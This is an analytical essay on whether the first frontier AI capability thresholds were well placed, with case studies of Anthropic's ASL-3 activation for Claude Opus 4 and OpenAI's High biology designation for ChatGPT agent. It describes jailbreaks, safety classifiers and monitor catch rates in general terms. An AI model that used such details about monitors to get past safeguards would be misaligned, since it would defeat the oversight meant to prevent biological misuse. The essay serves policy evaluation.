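# Were the First Frontier AI Capability Thresholds Set in the Right Place?

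## What the first thresholds were and how to judge them

A capability threshold is a written description of what an AI model must be able to do before its developer has to add stronger safeguards. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) wrote the first ones between September 2023 and October 2024. The thresholds concern abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, attacking well-defended computer systems, or carrying out AI research without people. The companies did not think their models of the time posed such dangers, but they wrote the thresholds anyway because the safeguards take a long time to build. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) later used the term "evidence dilemma" for this problem, in which work on preventing a severe harm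 has to start before anyone has clear evidence of the capability behind it.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from two similarly named ideas. Compute thresholds use the amount of computation spent on training as a first filter for models worth a closer look. Risk thresholds set a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A capability threshold is easier to test than a risk threshold because it depends on what a model can do now rather than on future harm, but somebody still has to guess how the capability translates into harm.

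### How an if-then commitment works

A capability threshold comes with a promise that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that can coach a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The footnotes describe someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise, and put a substantial chance at something like more than 10 percent.

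The "then" requires the developer to offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. Both are needed because secure storage doesn't prevent jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules, and anyone who steals the weights can train the refusals away. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

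Part of the appeal of capability thresholds is political. People who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the second group expects the commitment to require little more than testing. They still have to agree on where to set the threshold and how to tell whether a model has reached it.

### Four documents in thirteen months

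Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. Its structure loosely follows the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a set of capabilities with measures for storing and releasing models that have them. ASL-1 was for plainly harmless systems, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the models of the time, including Claude 2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it either substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources, copy itself and keep running without human help. The policy defined a catastrophe as something on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, and to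 pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. It covered four risk categories (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, or CBRN; persuasion; and model autonomy), each with four levels from low to critical. A later rewrite, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, cut the levels to two. Under the original, OpenAI planned to score every model with and without safeguards. The score without safeguards would determine how hard the company had to work on security. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

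Google DeepMind came third, with a framework that Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. To set these levels, the drafters identified the main paths by which a model could cause harm, then asked what minimal set of capabilities a model would need to follow each path. Separate tables list levels of security and of deployment safeguards. But as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, the company did not tie particular safeguards to particular CCLs, so it had defined the thresholds but left for later much of what it would do when a model reached them.

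The last of the four is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, which took effect on 15 October 2024. In the first version, "ASL-3" could mean either a kind of model or a set of safeguards. In version 2.0, Anthropic used the term only for safeguards and introduced two new terms. A Capability Threshold is the level of capability at which stronger protections are needed, and Required Safeguards are the protections that must then be in place. Anthropic set thresholds for CBRN weapons and automated AI research, and separately listed capabilities it would monitor but had not yet set thresholds for.

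None of the companies claimed to know where the thresholds belonged. OpenAI called its levels "speculative". Anthropic compared its scheme to building an airplane while flying it, and expected that the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two". Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025, which it expected to be well before the risks materialized. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's forecasts have dates, so they can be checked against later events. Even after a year of experience, Anthropic said in a footnote to its CBRN threshold that it was uncertain how to choose a specific one. One early reader of OpenAI's beta complained on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, that the danger levels "feel high", worrying that safeguards would arrive too late.

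So it would be unsurprising if some of these thresholds were misplaced. It is more informative to know whether they were set too high or too low, and why.

### Threshold, proxy test and trigger rule

If a company turns on stronger safeguards and critics say the model was harmless, they might mean one of three things. They might think the threshold describes an ability that isn't dangerous. They might accept the threshold but think the company's test was bad at detecting that ability. Or they might accept both the threshold and the test but think the company acted on too little evidence. Each complaint calls for a different fix, and arguments about "the threshold" often confuse them.

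Most misuse thresholds depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than with a stated baseline, such as internet search. In 2023 Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks, and ruled out including other companies' language models in the baseline. Otherwise each company could justify its dangerous model by pointing to one already available. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy fixed the baseline at the online resources of 2023, for an attacker with funding and up to a year to spend on the task. Uplift over that fixed baseline will tend to grow as models improve, but the same system might show no uplift over a baseline that included every freely available model.

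A proxy test is the evaluation a developer runs to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. It stands in for a real experiment that nobody can run. The Carnegie Endowment described that experiment: researchers would recruit determined people without expertise, give some of them the model and the rest only ordinary resources, tell all of them to make and release a weapon, and count the successes. Researchers could instead set laboratory tasks that pose similar difficulties with a harmless organism. They could also have a human expert answer questions by chat, in place of a future model, to learn which steps people most need help with. The cheapest option, and the usual one in 2024, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

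The question-based tests are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but one that does well may only be good at answering questions. Once models start passing, the developer needs a harder test or has to decide without one. Testers can also miss an ability because they prompted the model poorly or gave it the wrong tools, or credit it with an ability when it has only memorized similar problems.

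Companies tried to allow for some of this with a safety buffer measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Let T be the effective compute at which a model would reach the threshold. Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at about T/6, and planned to run them after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model is just under T/6 at one round of testing and doesn't trigger the tests. The next round comes at just under two-thirds of T, so the company still finds out before the threshold, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase, using tests it was confident would trigger before a model came within a factor of six of a CCL. In the worst case, the next round comes when the model is almost exactly at the CCL, unless the tests trigger earlier than that stated minimum.

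Both calculations assume that someone can locate T. By October 2024, Anthropic had dropped the sixfold figure because it judged the science of evaluations too immature to support a precise buffer.

Because of the buffer, a test that works as intended will trigger on a model that does not yet have the dangerous capability, so such a result alone is not evidence that the threshold was misplaced. Anthropic had also planned for tests that triggered much too soon. If analysis showed that the buffer was larger than sixfold and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of risk, the company would write new tests and amend the policy before resuming training.

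The trigger rule sets how sure a developer must be before it acts. OpenAI's security and deployment commitments applied when a model reached a level or when the company forecast that it would. In Anthropic's first RSP, a positive test triggered the response. The 2024 version reversed the burden of proof. Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold, and if it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The company foresaw that there might be a long period in which it could not show that its models were close to the threshold but could not rule out the risk either. Applying the safeguards in that situation, without having concluded that the model has crossed the threshold, is called precautionary activation.

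A rule like "act unless you can rule out a dangerous capability" cannot be taken quite literally. The Carnegie Endowment thought it would probably never be possible to rule one out completely. If so, the rule would apply to every model. In practice, the company decides when it has ruled the capability out, and its decision depends on a probability threshold that nobody has written down.

### Too early, too late, too vague

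Safeguards came too early if the developer imposed them while the risk was negligible, and too late if the capability, or the harm itself, appeared before the threshold triggered them. A threshold was too vague if informed assessors with the same evidence could not agree whether a model had crossed it.

It is harder than it looks to prove that a threshold was triggered too early. It must turn out that the model lacked the capability, and the chance that it had the capability must also have been negligible on the evidence available at the time. A threshold was triggered too late if, for example, a model could do the dangerous thing for six months under the weaker safeguards, even if nobody took advantage.

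Vagueness is a different failure from setting a threshold too early or too late, because a vague threshold has no definite crossing point. It is also common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies, a larger and later group than the original three, against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, though the benchmark is demanding for such a young field. The thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. This makes them vague, because two careful people can read "severe" differently without either making a mistake.

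A numerical threshold can be clear and still be in the wrong place. The first RSP set its autonomy threshold at a 50% aggregate success rate on a listed set of tasks, but a year later Anthropic decided that capabilities at that level did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how clear a threshold is. Anthropic keeps a list of the specific CBRN abilities that would lead it to act but treats the list as sensitive, so the threshold may be more precise than it looks to people who haven't seen the list.

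### When acting is the right decision

Whether a developer should have applied safeguards depends on three quantities: the probability p that the capability is present, the harm H that the safeguards would avert if it is, and the cost C of the safeguards. Applying them incurs C whether or not the capability is present, and averts an expected harm of p × H. The developer should therefore apply them when p × H exceeds C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/H.

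Suppose, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, that the safeguards cost 1 unit and avert 50 units of harm if the model has the capability. The trigger then belongs at p = 1/50, or 2%. If the company puts the probability at 5%, activating the safeguards averts 2.5 units of expected harm for a cost of 1, so the company should activate them. There is still a 95% chance that the model lacks the capability and the activation will later look like a waste. Across twenty such models, the company spends 20 units and averts 50 on average, because on average one of them has the capability. About nineteen of the activations will look unneeded in retrospect, but each was the right decision given the 5% estimate.

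The same reasoning justifies some decisions not to act. At p = 1%, the company should not act, and any harm that follows would not prove the decision wrong, though people would have good reason to ask where the 1% came from.

C covers more than money. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees, and safeguards can also delay products or turn away legitimate scientists. C is far higher for a halt in training than for a filter on biology questions. If C were 10 units for a halt in the invented example, and the halt averted the same harm, the trigger would rise from 2% to 20%. A level of suspicion that justifies the filter may not justify the halt, so a single trigger for every safeguard is probably a mistake.

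H is also hard to estimate. If the safeguards stop only half of the attacks, they avert only half of the harm. H also depends on what other companies do, because an attacker who is blocked on one model may switch to another. Anthropic allowed for this in its 2024 policy, where it wrote that it might lower its Required Safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

One objection to this rule is that p and H are highly uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledged that some people doubt that weighing costs and benefits ahead of time will ever be useful. The uncertainty matters when p is near C/H, because a small change in the estimate then flips the decision. It matters much less when the averted harm is fifty times the cost, because the company should then make the same decision whether p is 10% or 40%. Under the rule, critics also have to specify which quantity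 they dispute.

### Two limits of hindsight

Safeguards can prevent the harm that would have shown they were needed. If a company blocks dangerous requests and a year passes without an attack, the model may have been harmless, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried. Researchers can later test the model with its safeguards removed and run trials with volunteers to measure uplift on harmless versions of the task. This improves the estimate of p but helps much less with estimating H, because nobody can observe the attacks that would have happened under weaker protection.

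The other limit is the small number of cases. Suppose two companies both activate safeguards when they estimate a 5% chance that a model has the capability. The first is well calibrated, so 5% of its suspected models really have it, but for the second company 20% do. A single activation on a model that turns out to be harmless barely distinguishes the companies, since it happens 95% of the time for the first and 80% of the time for the second. Ten harmless models in a row would happen about 60% of the time for the first and 11% for the second, assuming that the cases are independent. That is only modest evidence, and real cases are unlikely to be independent when a developer applies similar tests to successive versions of similar models. A judgement on any one activation therefore has to rest mainly on what the company knew when it acted.

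## Anthropic's ASL-3 biology threshold and Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had applied them to a model. Its own rule called for the safeguards because it could no longer show that Opus 4 was unable to help an amateur make a biological weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could. The company published a good deal of its evidence, so outsiders can check much of its reasoning.

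### How the wording changed

Under the first RSP, a model reached ASL-3 for misuse if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with access to search engines and textbooks. Anthropic thought a model might do this by spreading a capability to more people, making an attack cheaper, or making a new kind of attack possible.

That wording describes a risk to the world, so to test it Anthropic would have had to estimate who might attempt an attack, how likely they were to succeed unaided, and how much the model changed their chances. Anthropic planned to do this in stages with biosecurity experts, and admitted to "fundamental uncertainties and disagreements about every layer" of the work. The broad wording had the advantage of covering both a trained virologist who saves a year's work and a beginner who learns the basics. It also meant that a model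 might drop back to ASL-2 if society's defenses against biological attack improved.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a description of an ability. A model would cross the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, make or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. This is easier to test, because a company can recruit people with roughly that background for a trial. Measuring the model's help against a fixed baseline of 2023 online resources also helped in principle, because it put successive models on one scale.

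Other parts of the test became harder to apply. Nobody can give a control group in 2025 the internet of 2023, and a trial lasting a few days is a poor measure of what an attacker could do in a year. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that the comparison was hard to make in practice. It did not quantify "significantly", just as it had not quantified "substantially". The definition also no longer included trained people. By version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic was calling this threshold CBRN-3. It also had a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program with its own experts. Neither threshold describes a trained biologist working alone, whom the 2023 wording would have covered.

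The 2024 policy also contained a smaller ambiguity. In the main text, to meet the threshold, a model must help people create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, but in the appendix it must help them with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one. The first wording requires help through the whole process, while the second requires only a lot of help with a single stage. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, still contained both wordings. The difference matters for Opus 4 because it was strong on some stages and weak on others.

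### A decision that came before the results

Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below the threshold for release under ASL-2. But people using that model had done somewhat better on weapons-related proxy tasks, and the company expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to apply the ASL-3 safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted the safeguards to be working before they were needed and expected the first version to need fixes.

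Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), published alongside Opus 4, also covers a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The company then tested several snapshots of each model from different points in training, including "helpful-only" versions without the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It based the decision on scores achieved by any snapshot, which guards against underrating the model. Its Frontier Red Team reported the findings, and a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticized the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then decided that Opus 4 would have ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 would stay at ASL-2.

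In its announcement, Anthropic presented the activation as a choice, noting that the RSP allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But once Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, its trigger rule required the same safeguards anyway.

Anthropic had decided on the safeguards in advance and had already done much of the work. The activation therefore doesn't show whether the same ambiguous results would have stopped a company that had built no safeguards and hoped to release on schedule.

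### Seven tests, no common verdict

Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds. A rule-out test is one on which a poor score lets the company conclude that a model is below the threshold. A rule-in test is meant to show positively that the model has crossed it, and usually requires a trial with human participants, which costs more and takes longer. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic concentrated on ruling capabilities out. These are the biology tests it reported for ASL-3:

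| Test | Anthropic's bar | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-acquisition trial with human participants | Uplift of 2.8× or less is acceptable; 5× or more is significant added risk | 2.53× |
| Three days of questioning by biosecurity specialists | No fixed bar; a written judgment | Substantially more risk at some stages, but still critical errors |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
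| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the bar, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80% | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades screening | Do both for at least one pathogen | Either one, never both |
| Four sets of laboratory-biology questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

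The most worrying result came from the long virology tasks, in which an AI agent had to plan a workflow and design laboratory protocols for acquiring a pathogen. Opus 4 scored 83% on one of the two tasks, above the threshold meant to rule ASL-3 in. That score is the best of five attempts, though, and an attacker without expertise may not be able to tell which attempt to trust. For a different set of biology questions, Anthropic itself preferred the average score because an adversary could not verify the answers. Opus 4's improvement over earlier models also came mainly from designing genetic sequences rather than laboratory protocols.

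Several other tests were no longer useful. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the human experts on the virology questions with images, so there was little to learn about Opus 4 from its passing them too. Opus 4 did slightly worse on the weapons questions than Sonnet 3.7, which scored 18, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

Failing a single rule-out test clears a model only if the test measures an ability the model would need to advise on weapons. A model that can't evade DNA screening might still help someone who finds another source of material, and a model that misreads figures in papers might still give good advice in words. Anthropic evidently did not treat any of these failures as decisive. It combined the results by judgment, and it tied the ASL-3 decision most directly to the result of the trial with people.

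### The weapons-acquisition trial

Anthropic contracted participants through the outside companies SepalAI and Mercor and placed them in groups of eight to ten. Everyone had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed, either Opus 4 or an early version of Sonnet 4. They could use any software, including Claude's extended thinking mode and research tools, but received no hints about how to use it. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

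The control group averaged 25% ± 13 points, participants with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13. Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. When Deloitte applied its updated rubric to the earlier trial, the uplift for Sonnet 3.7 was 1.53×. Every participant, with or without a model, had at least one critical failure.

Opus 4's score of 2.53× was therefore below 2.8×, the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds, and in the range the company had called acceptable. Anthropic nonetheless judged the score close enough to 2.8× that it could not rule out ASL-3.

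That was a reasonable way to treat such a small trial. With the control group at 25%, an uplift of 2.8× corresponds to a score of 70%, only seven points above the Opus 4 group's score. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the same Opus 4 score would have produced an uplift of exactly 2.8×. By a rough calculation, the standard error of the uplift ratio is about 0.5 if the margins are standard deviations within groups of nine people, and about 1.4 if they are already standard errors. Both are larger than the 0.27 gap between 2.53 and 2.8, so the trial could not reliably distinguish the two.

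The upper bar, a 5× uplift meant to indicate significant added risk, may have been impossible to reach. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research organization Epoch AI, pointed out that five times the control group's 25% score is 125%. If scores stop at 100%, the largest possible uplift was 4×. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a post on LessWrong, raises the same objection and quotes a reply, apparently from Anthropic, that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". Anthropic also listed an alternative bar, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible, because the assisted group would have had to score 105%. If it means a score of 80%, the Opus 4 group was 17 points short.

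A more basic difficulty is that a rubric can give partial credit for work that would not produce a weapon. Suppose, as a simplification, that a project has five independent stages, all of which must succeed, and that the average rubric score is the chance of completing each one. The control group's chance of finishing is then 0.25 to the fifth power, about 0.1%. With Opus 4 it is 0.63 to the fifth power, about 10%, so an uplift of 2.5× per stage becomes a hundredfold uplift overall. But if nobody in either group can complete one of the stages, the chance of success is close to zero for both and the model makes almost no difference. The measured uplift of 2.53× is compatible with both cases, and the critical failures make the second hard to dismiss.

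Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift on a test translates into uplift in the real world, and said its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, seems to have drawn on something similar when he discussed the synthesis of a virus like the one that causes COVID, or a more dangerous flu. Perrigo's *TIME* article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, quoted him as saying that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible", which is a stronger claim than the trial alone could support.

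The trial had faults, but it was unusual, and most developers were deciding with less evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies, credits only Anthropic with such a trial, although Ho and Berg also mention a text-based trial for Meta's Llama 3.

### What the safeguards did and what they cost

The most visible new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of material in real time. To train them, Anthropic described prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be legitimate but come close to the danger, then generated artificial examples of each. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's defenses, and worried less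 about users extracting one isolated fact, because its experts thought an amateur would need repeated help over a long project.

Because some jailbreaks would still get past the classifiers, Anthropic added slower, after-the-fact monitoring, paid researchers to report weaknesses, and planned to repair the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering one. Organizations with legitimate needs could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking.

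The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Weights are very large files, so a thief who has to copy them slowly is more likely to get caught. The controls were designed mainly against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. The ASL-3 security standard did not cover attacks by a government that specifically targeted Anthropic.

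Part of C, the cost of the safeguards, fell on users, because classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, most likely those from people who work in biology. The classifiers also use computing power on every conversation they check. Anthropic expected the mistaken blocks to affect only a narrow range of traffic and called the extra computing "moderate", but it didn't quantify C in either description. Both are still far smaller burdens than delaying or withholding the model, and users kept access to nearly everything it could do.

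The security work was the larger expense, since Anthropic had expected it to occupy 5 to 10% of its staff, but most of that spending was not specific to Opus 4. If a later model was going to need the same protection, the only expense that counts against activating early is that Anthropic spent the money sooner and paid to run the protections in the months between. Anthropic also gained some months of practice with a new system on a model that may not have needed it, and it is better to find faults then than after the danger is certain.

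When Anthropic reran the biology prompts from a set of plainly harmful requests with the new safeguards, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. This was a fairly easy test, because a determined attacker would disguise the request. An attacker could also have used another company's model. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, and OpenAI did not take the equivalent step until later that year.

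### The option to remove the protections

Anthropic called the activation provisional. It said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. This was sensible, because a company that can never reverse a precaution has a reason to avoid taking it.

There is no sign that Anthropic ever used the option. In August 2025 it released a successor, Claude Opus 4.1. The contents of the *Claude 4.1 System Card* list tests to rule out ASL-4 first, followed by "additional" automated tests for ASL-3. In a later account, Anthropic still described the original activation as precautionary. Keeping the safeguards does not show that Anthropic found Opus 4 needed them. Once more capable models were on the way, the company had little reason to spend months settling the status of an old one, so the question may have lapsed.

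Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, including the warning-sign tests for it, before activating ASL-3. On the day of the launch, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not done this. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4, which is true of CBRN-4. But the policy lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised, and it left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update. Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 was far below that level, so the gap probably did no immediate harm. Still, the company had reached one threshold before it finished preparing for the next, which the promise was supposed to prevent.

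### Whether Anthropic acted too early

To show that the safeguards came too early, a critic would need evidence that the chance of dangerous help from Opus 4 was negligible. The best argument for this is that the tests left out two obstacles, which Ho and Berg discuss. Making a virus takes manual skill, which people acquire by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. A written plan tests very little of either. Ho and Berg found some merit in both objections but thought neither was conclusive, since expert virologists don't appear to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles and quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories.

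They concluded that the existing tests do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because the trigger rule did not require proof that Opus 4 was dangerous. One result was past the rule-in line and another was barely inside the acceptable range, so Anthropic could not confidently rule out the danger. The burden of a narrow filter is so small compared with the harm of a pandemic that even a few percent chance of danger would have been enough to justify turning it on.

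Anthropic was still evaluating Opus 4 when it released the model, and remarked that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold. The policy's phrase "significantly help" is vague, but most of the uncertainty came from the tests. Anthropic had numbers for the acquisition trial, but they weren't enough to settle the matter because nobody knew how to convert the score of a two-day plan into the chance of a working weapon. A numerical threshold, such as a tenfold increase in successful attacks, would have been clearer but just as hard to test. Anthropic had already funded longer studies of laboratory skill to reduce the uncertainty from the tests.

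Weak tests are tolerable when a company responds to doubt with a modest precaution, but more worrying when it uses them to clear a model. Anthropic's decision on Sonnet 4 therefore deserves more scrutiny than it got. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two long virology tasks. Both scores are above the 50% line for ruling out ASL-3, in a middle range that Anthropic itself had defined as requiring additional evaluation. Anthropic also had reassuring evidence from Deloitte's specialists, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and from the acquisition trial, where its uplift was only 1.70×. But the trial used an early snapshot that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more tests, said it did not expect them to change its conclusion, and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

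## OpenAI's High biology threshold and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. On 17 July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks for a user. This was the first product OpenAI had treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

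Three months earlier, OpenAI had rewritten both the threshold and the rule about what happens when a model crosses it. Both changes affect how much outsiders can learn about the model from its label.

### What the 2025 rewrite moved

In the December 2023 beta, a model reached High if it could enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or if it could enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the criterion for novices. A model is now High if it gives people with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could get from the tools available in 2021.

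| What the model can do | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help an expert create a known threat | Medium | No level |
| Help an expert develop a novel threat that is not highly dangerous | High | No level |
| Help someone with basic training create a known threat | High | High |
| Help anyone at all create a known threat | Critical | High |
| Help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |
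| Complete the engineering or synthesis of a threat without people | Critical | Critical |

For novices with some training, the threshold stayed roughly where it was. It became slightly clearer because the new version sets its baseline at a specific date before ChatGPT's release, though "meaningful" is still undefined.

The larger change, which concerns experts, is that Version 2 has no level for weak novel threats. OpenAI had originally placed these at High because it considered them a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, for which vaccines might not exist. By dropping them, it gave up an early warning. It partly made up for this when it designed the safeguards for ChatGPT agent by also planning for experts who want to make known threats, although neither of its remaining levels covers them.

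OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological threats under these levels and made them a subject for further research. It reasoned that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

### Whether High became cheaper to declare

Both the beta and version 2 allow OpenAI to release a model that scores High without safeguards, provided the safeguards are good enough. Under the beta, the safeguards had to bring the model's score down to medium or below. Under version 2, the model keeps its High label, and the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

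In 2025 OpenAI changed how it decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough. It called its earlier plan to rerun capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

The criticism of the old method is fair. A model that refuses every dangerous question will score very low on a rerun of the evaluations, even if a determined user could get around its refusals. When the biosecurity organization SecureBio later tested GPT-5 with its safeguards on, the model refused every prompt in the agent and long-form evaluations. Under the old method, that result would have supported a low score without showing how hard the refusals were to get around. But the old method's medium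 score was at least a defined level, whereas "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify a number.

The rewrite let OpenAI release a product that it openly described as High, but it didn't remove a real ban. OpenAI also expected later models to reuse most of the same safeguards, so the first High designation takes a lot of effort and later ones take much less. When a designation takes less effort, it is reasonable to act at a lower probability of danger. That is good for safety, but it also makes each new High label weaker evidence about the model.

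ChatGPT agent was the first system OpenAI released under the safeguards for its High biology threshold. OpenAI put two automated monitors on all of its traffic: a fast classifier that identifies biology content, and a slower reasoning model that checks whether an answer is safe to show. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the slower monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI accepted that the monitors would sometimes block legitimate work. It described its protection of the model's weights only in general terms, so outsiders can't tell whether it met its own High standard for security.

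### ChatGPT agent beside o3

The natural comparison is with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in April without a High designation. Most of these tests used a "helpful-only" version of ChatGPT agent.

| Test | ChatGPT agent beside o3 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Both above 20% at every stage | None given |
| 350 virology questions with images | No higher than earlier models | All above the 40% human average, even the older GPT-4o |
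| 108 questions on faulty lab protocols | Ahead of o3 and all other models tested | All below the median expert's 42% |
| Questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | Both between 63% and 80% | 63% is the 80th-percentile expert; 80% is the expert consensus |
| SecureBio: 15 virology questions that o3 usually fails | Failed them, as o3 did | At least one expert had answered each |
| SecureBio: 10 questions needing a literature search | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for o3 | None given |

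The agent scored below o3 on two more sets of SecureBio questions, but the product changed during testing and began answering after about 15 seconds of thought, so those scores aren't a fair measure of its ability.

ChatGPT agent improved mostly on work that rewards searching and combining sources. The 4 out of 10 is only suggestive. If o3 has a 15% chance on each question, a model of equal ability would get four or more right about 5% of the time. SecureBio had also chosen questions that o3 tends to get wrong, which makes any new model look better by comparison. The lead on faulty protocols is fragile too. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 on that test, one point above the median expert, and lowered the figure after removing more cases in which the model could have found the answers online.

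Experts who used the system were more impressed. SecureBio's virologists found that they could combine background, experimental design and practical help in one request, which gave a clearer path to harm than earlier models did. Seven other specialists spent three to five hours each with the agent and rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields most, because they already have laboratory experience and judgment. Beginners would still lack practical skill, and the agent made errors that could set back even a semi-experienced person by months. The best evidence of uplift therefore concerned people with more training than the novices described in the threshold.

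To justify its decision, OpenAI argued that its models had been "on the cusp" of High for some time and that several small improvements, rather than one large jump, can add up to crossing the threshold. This reasoning is sensible because a company that compares each model only with the one before it may never find a step big enough to act on. But it requires a fixed threshold, and OpenAI gave expert scores for comparison without identifying a score, or a combination of scores, that would have put the agent over.

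### The novice study tested the safeguards

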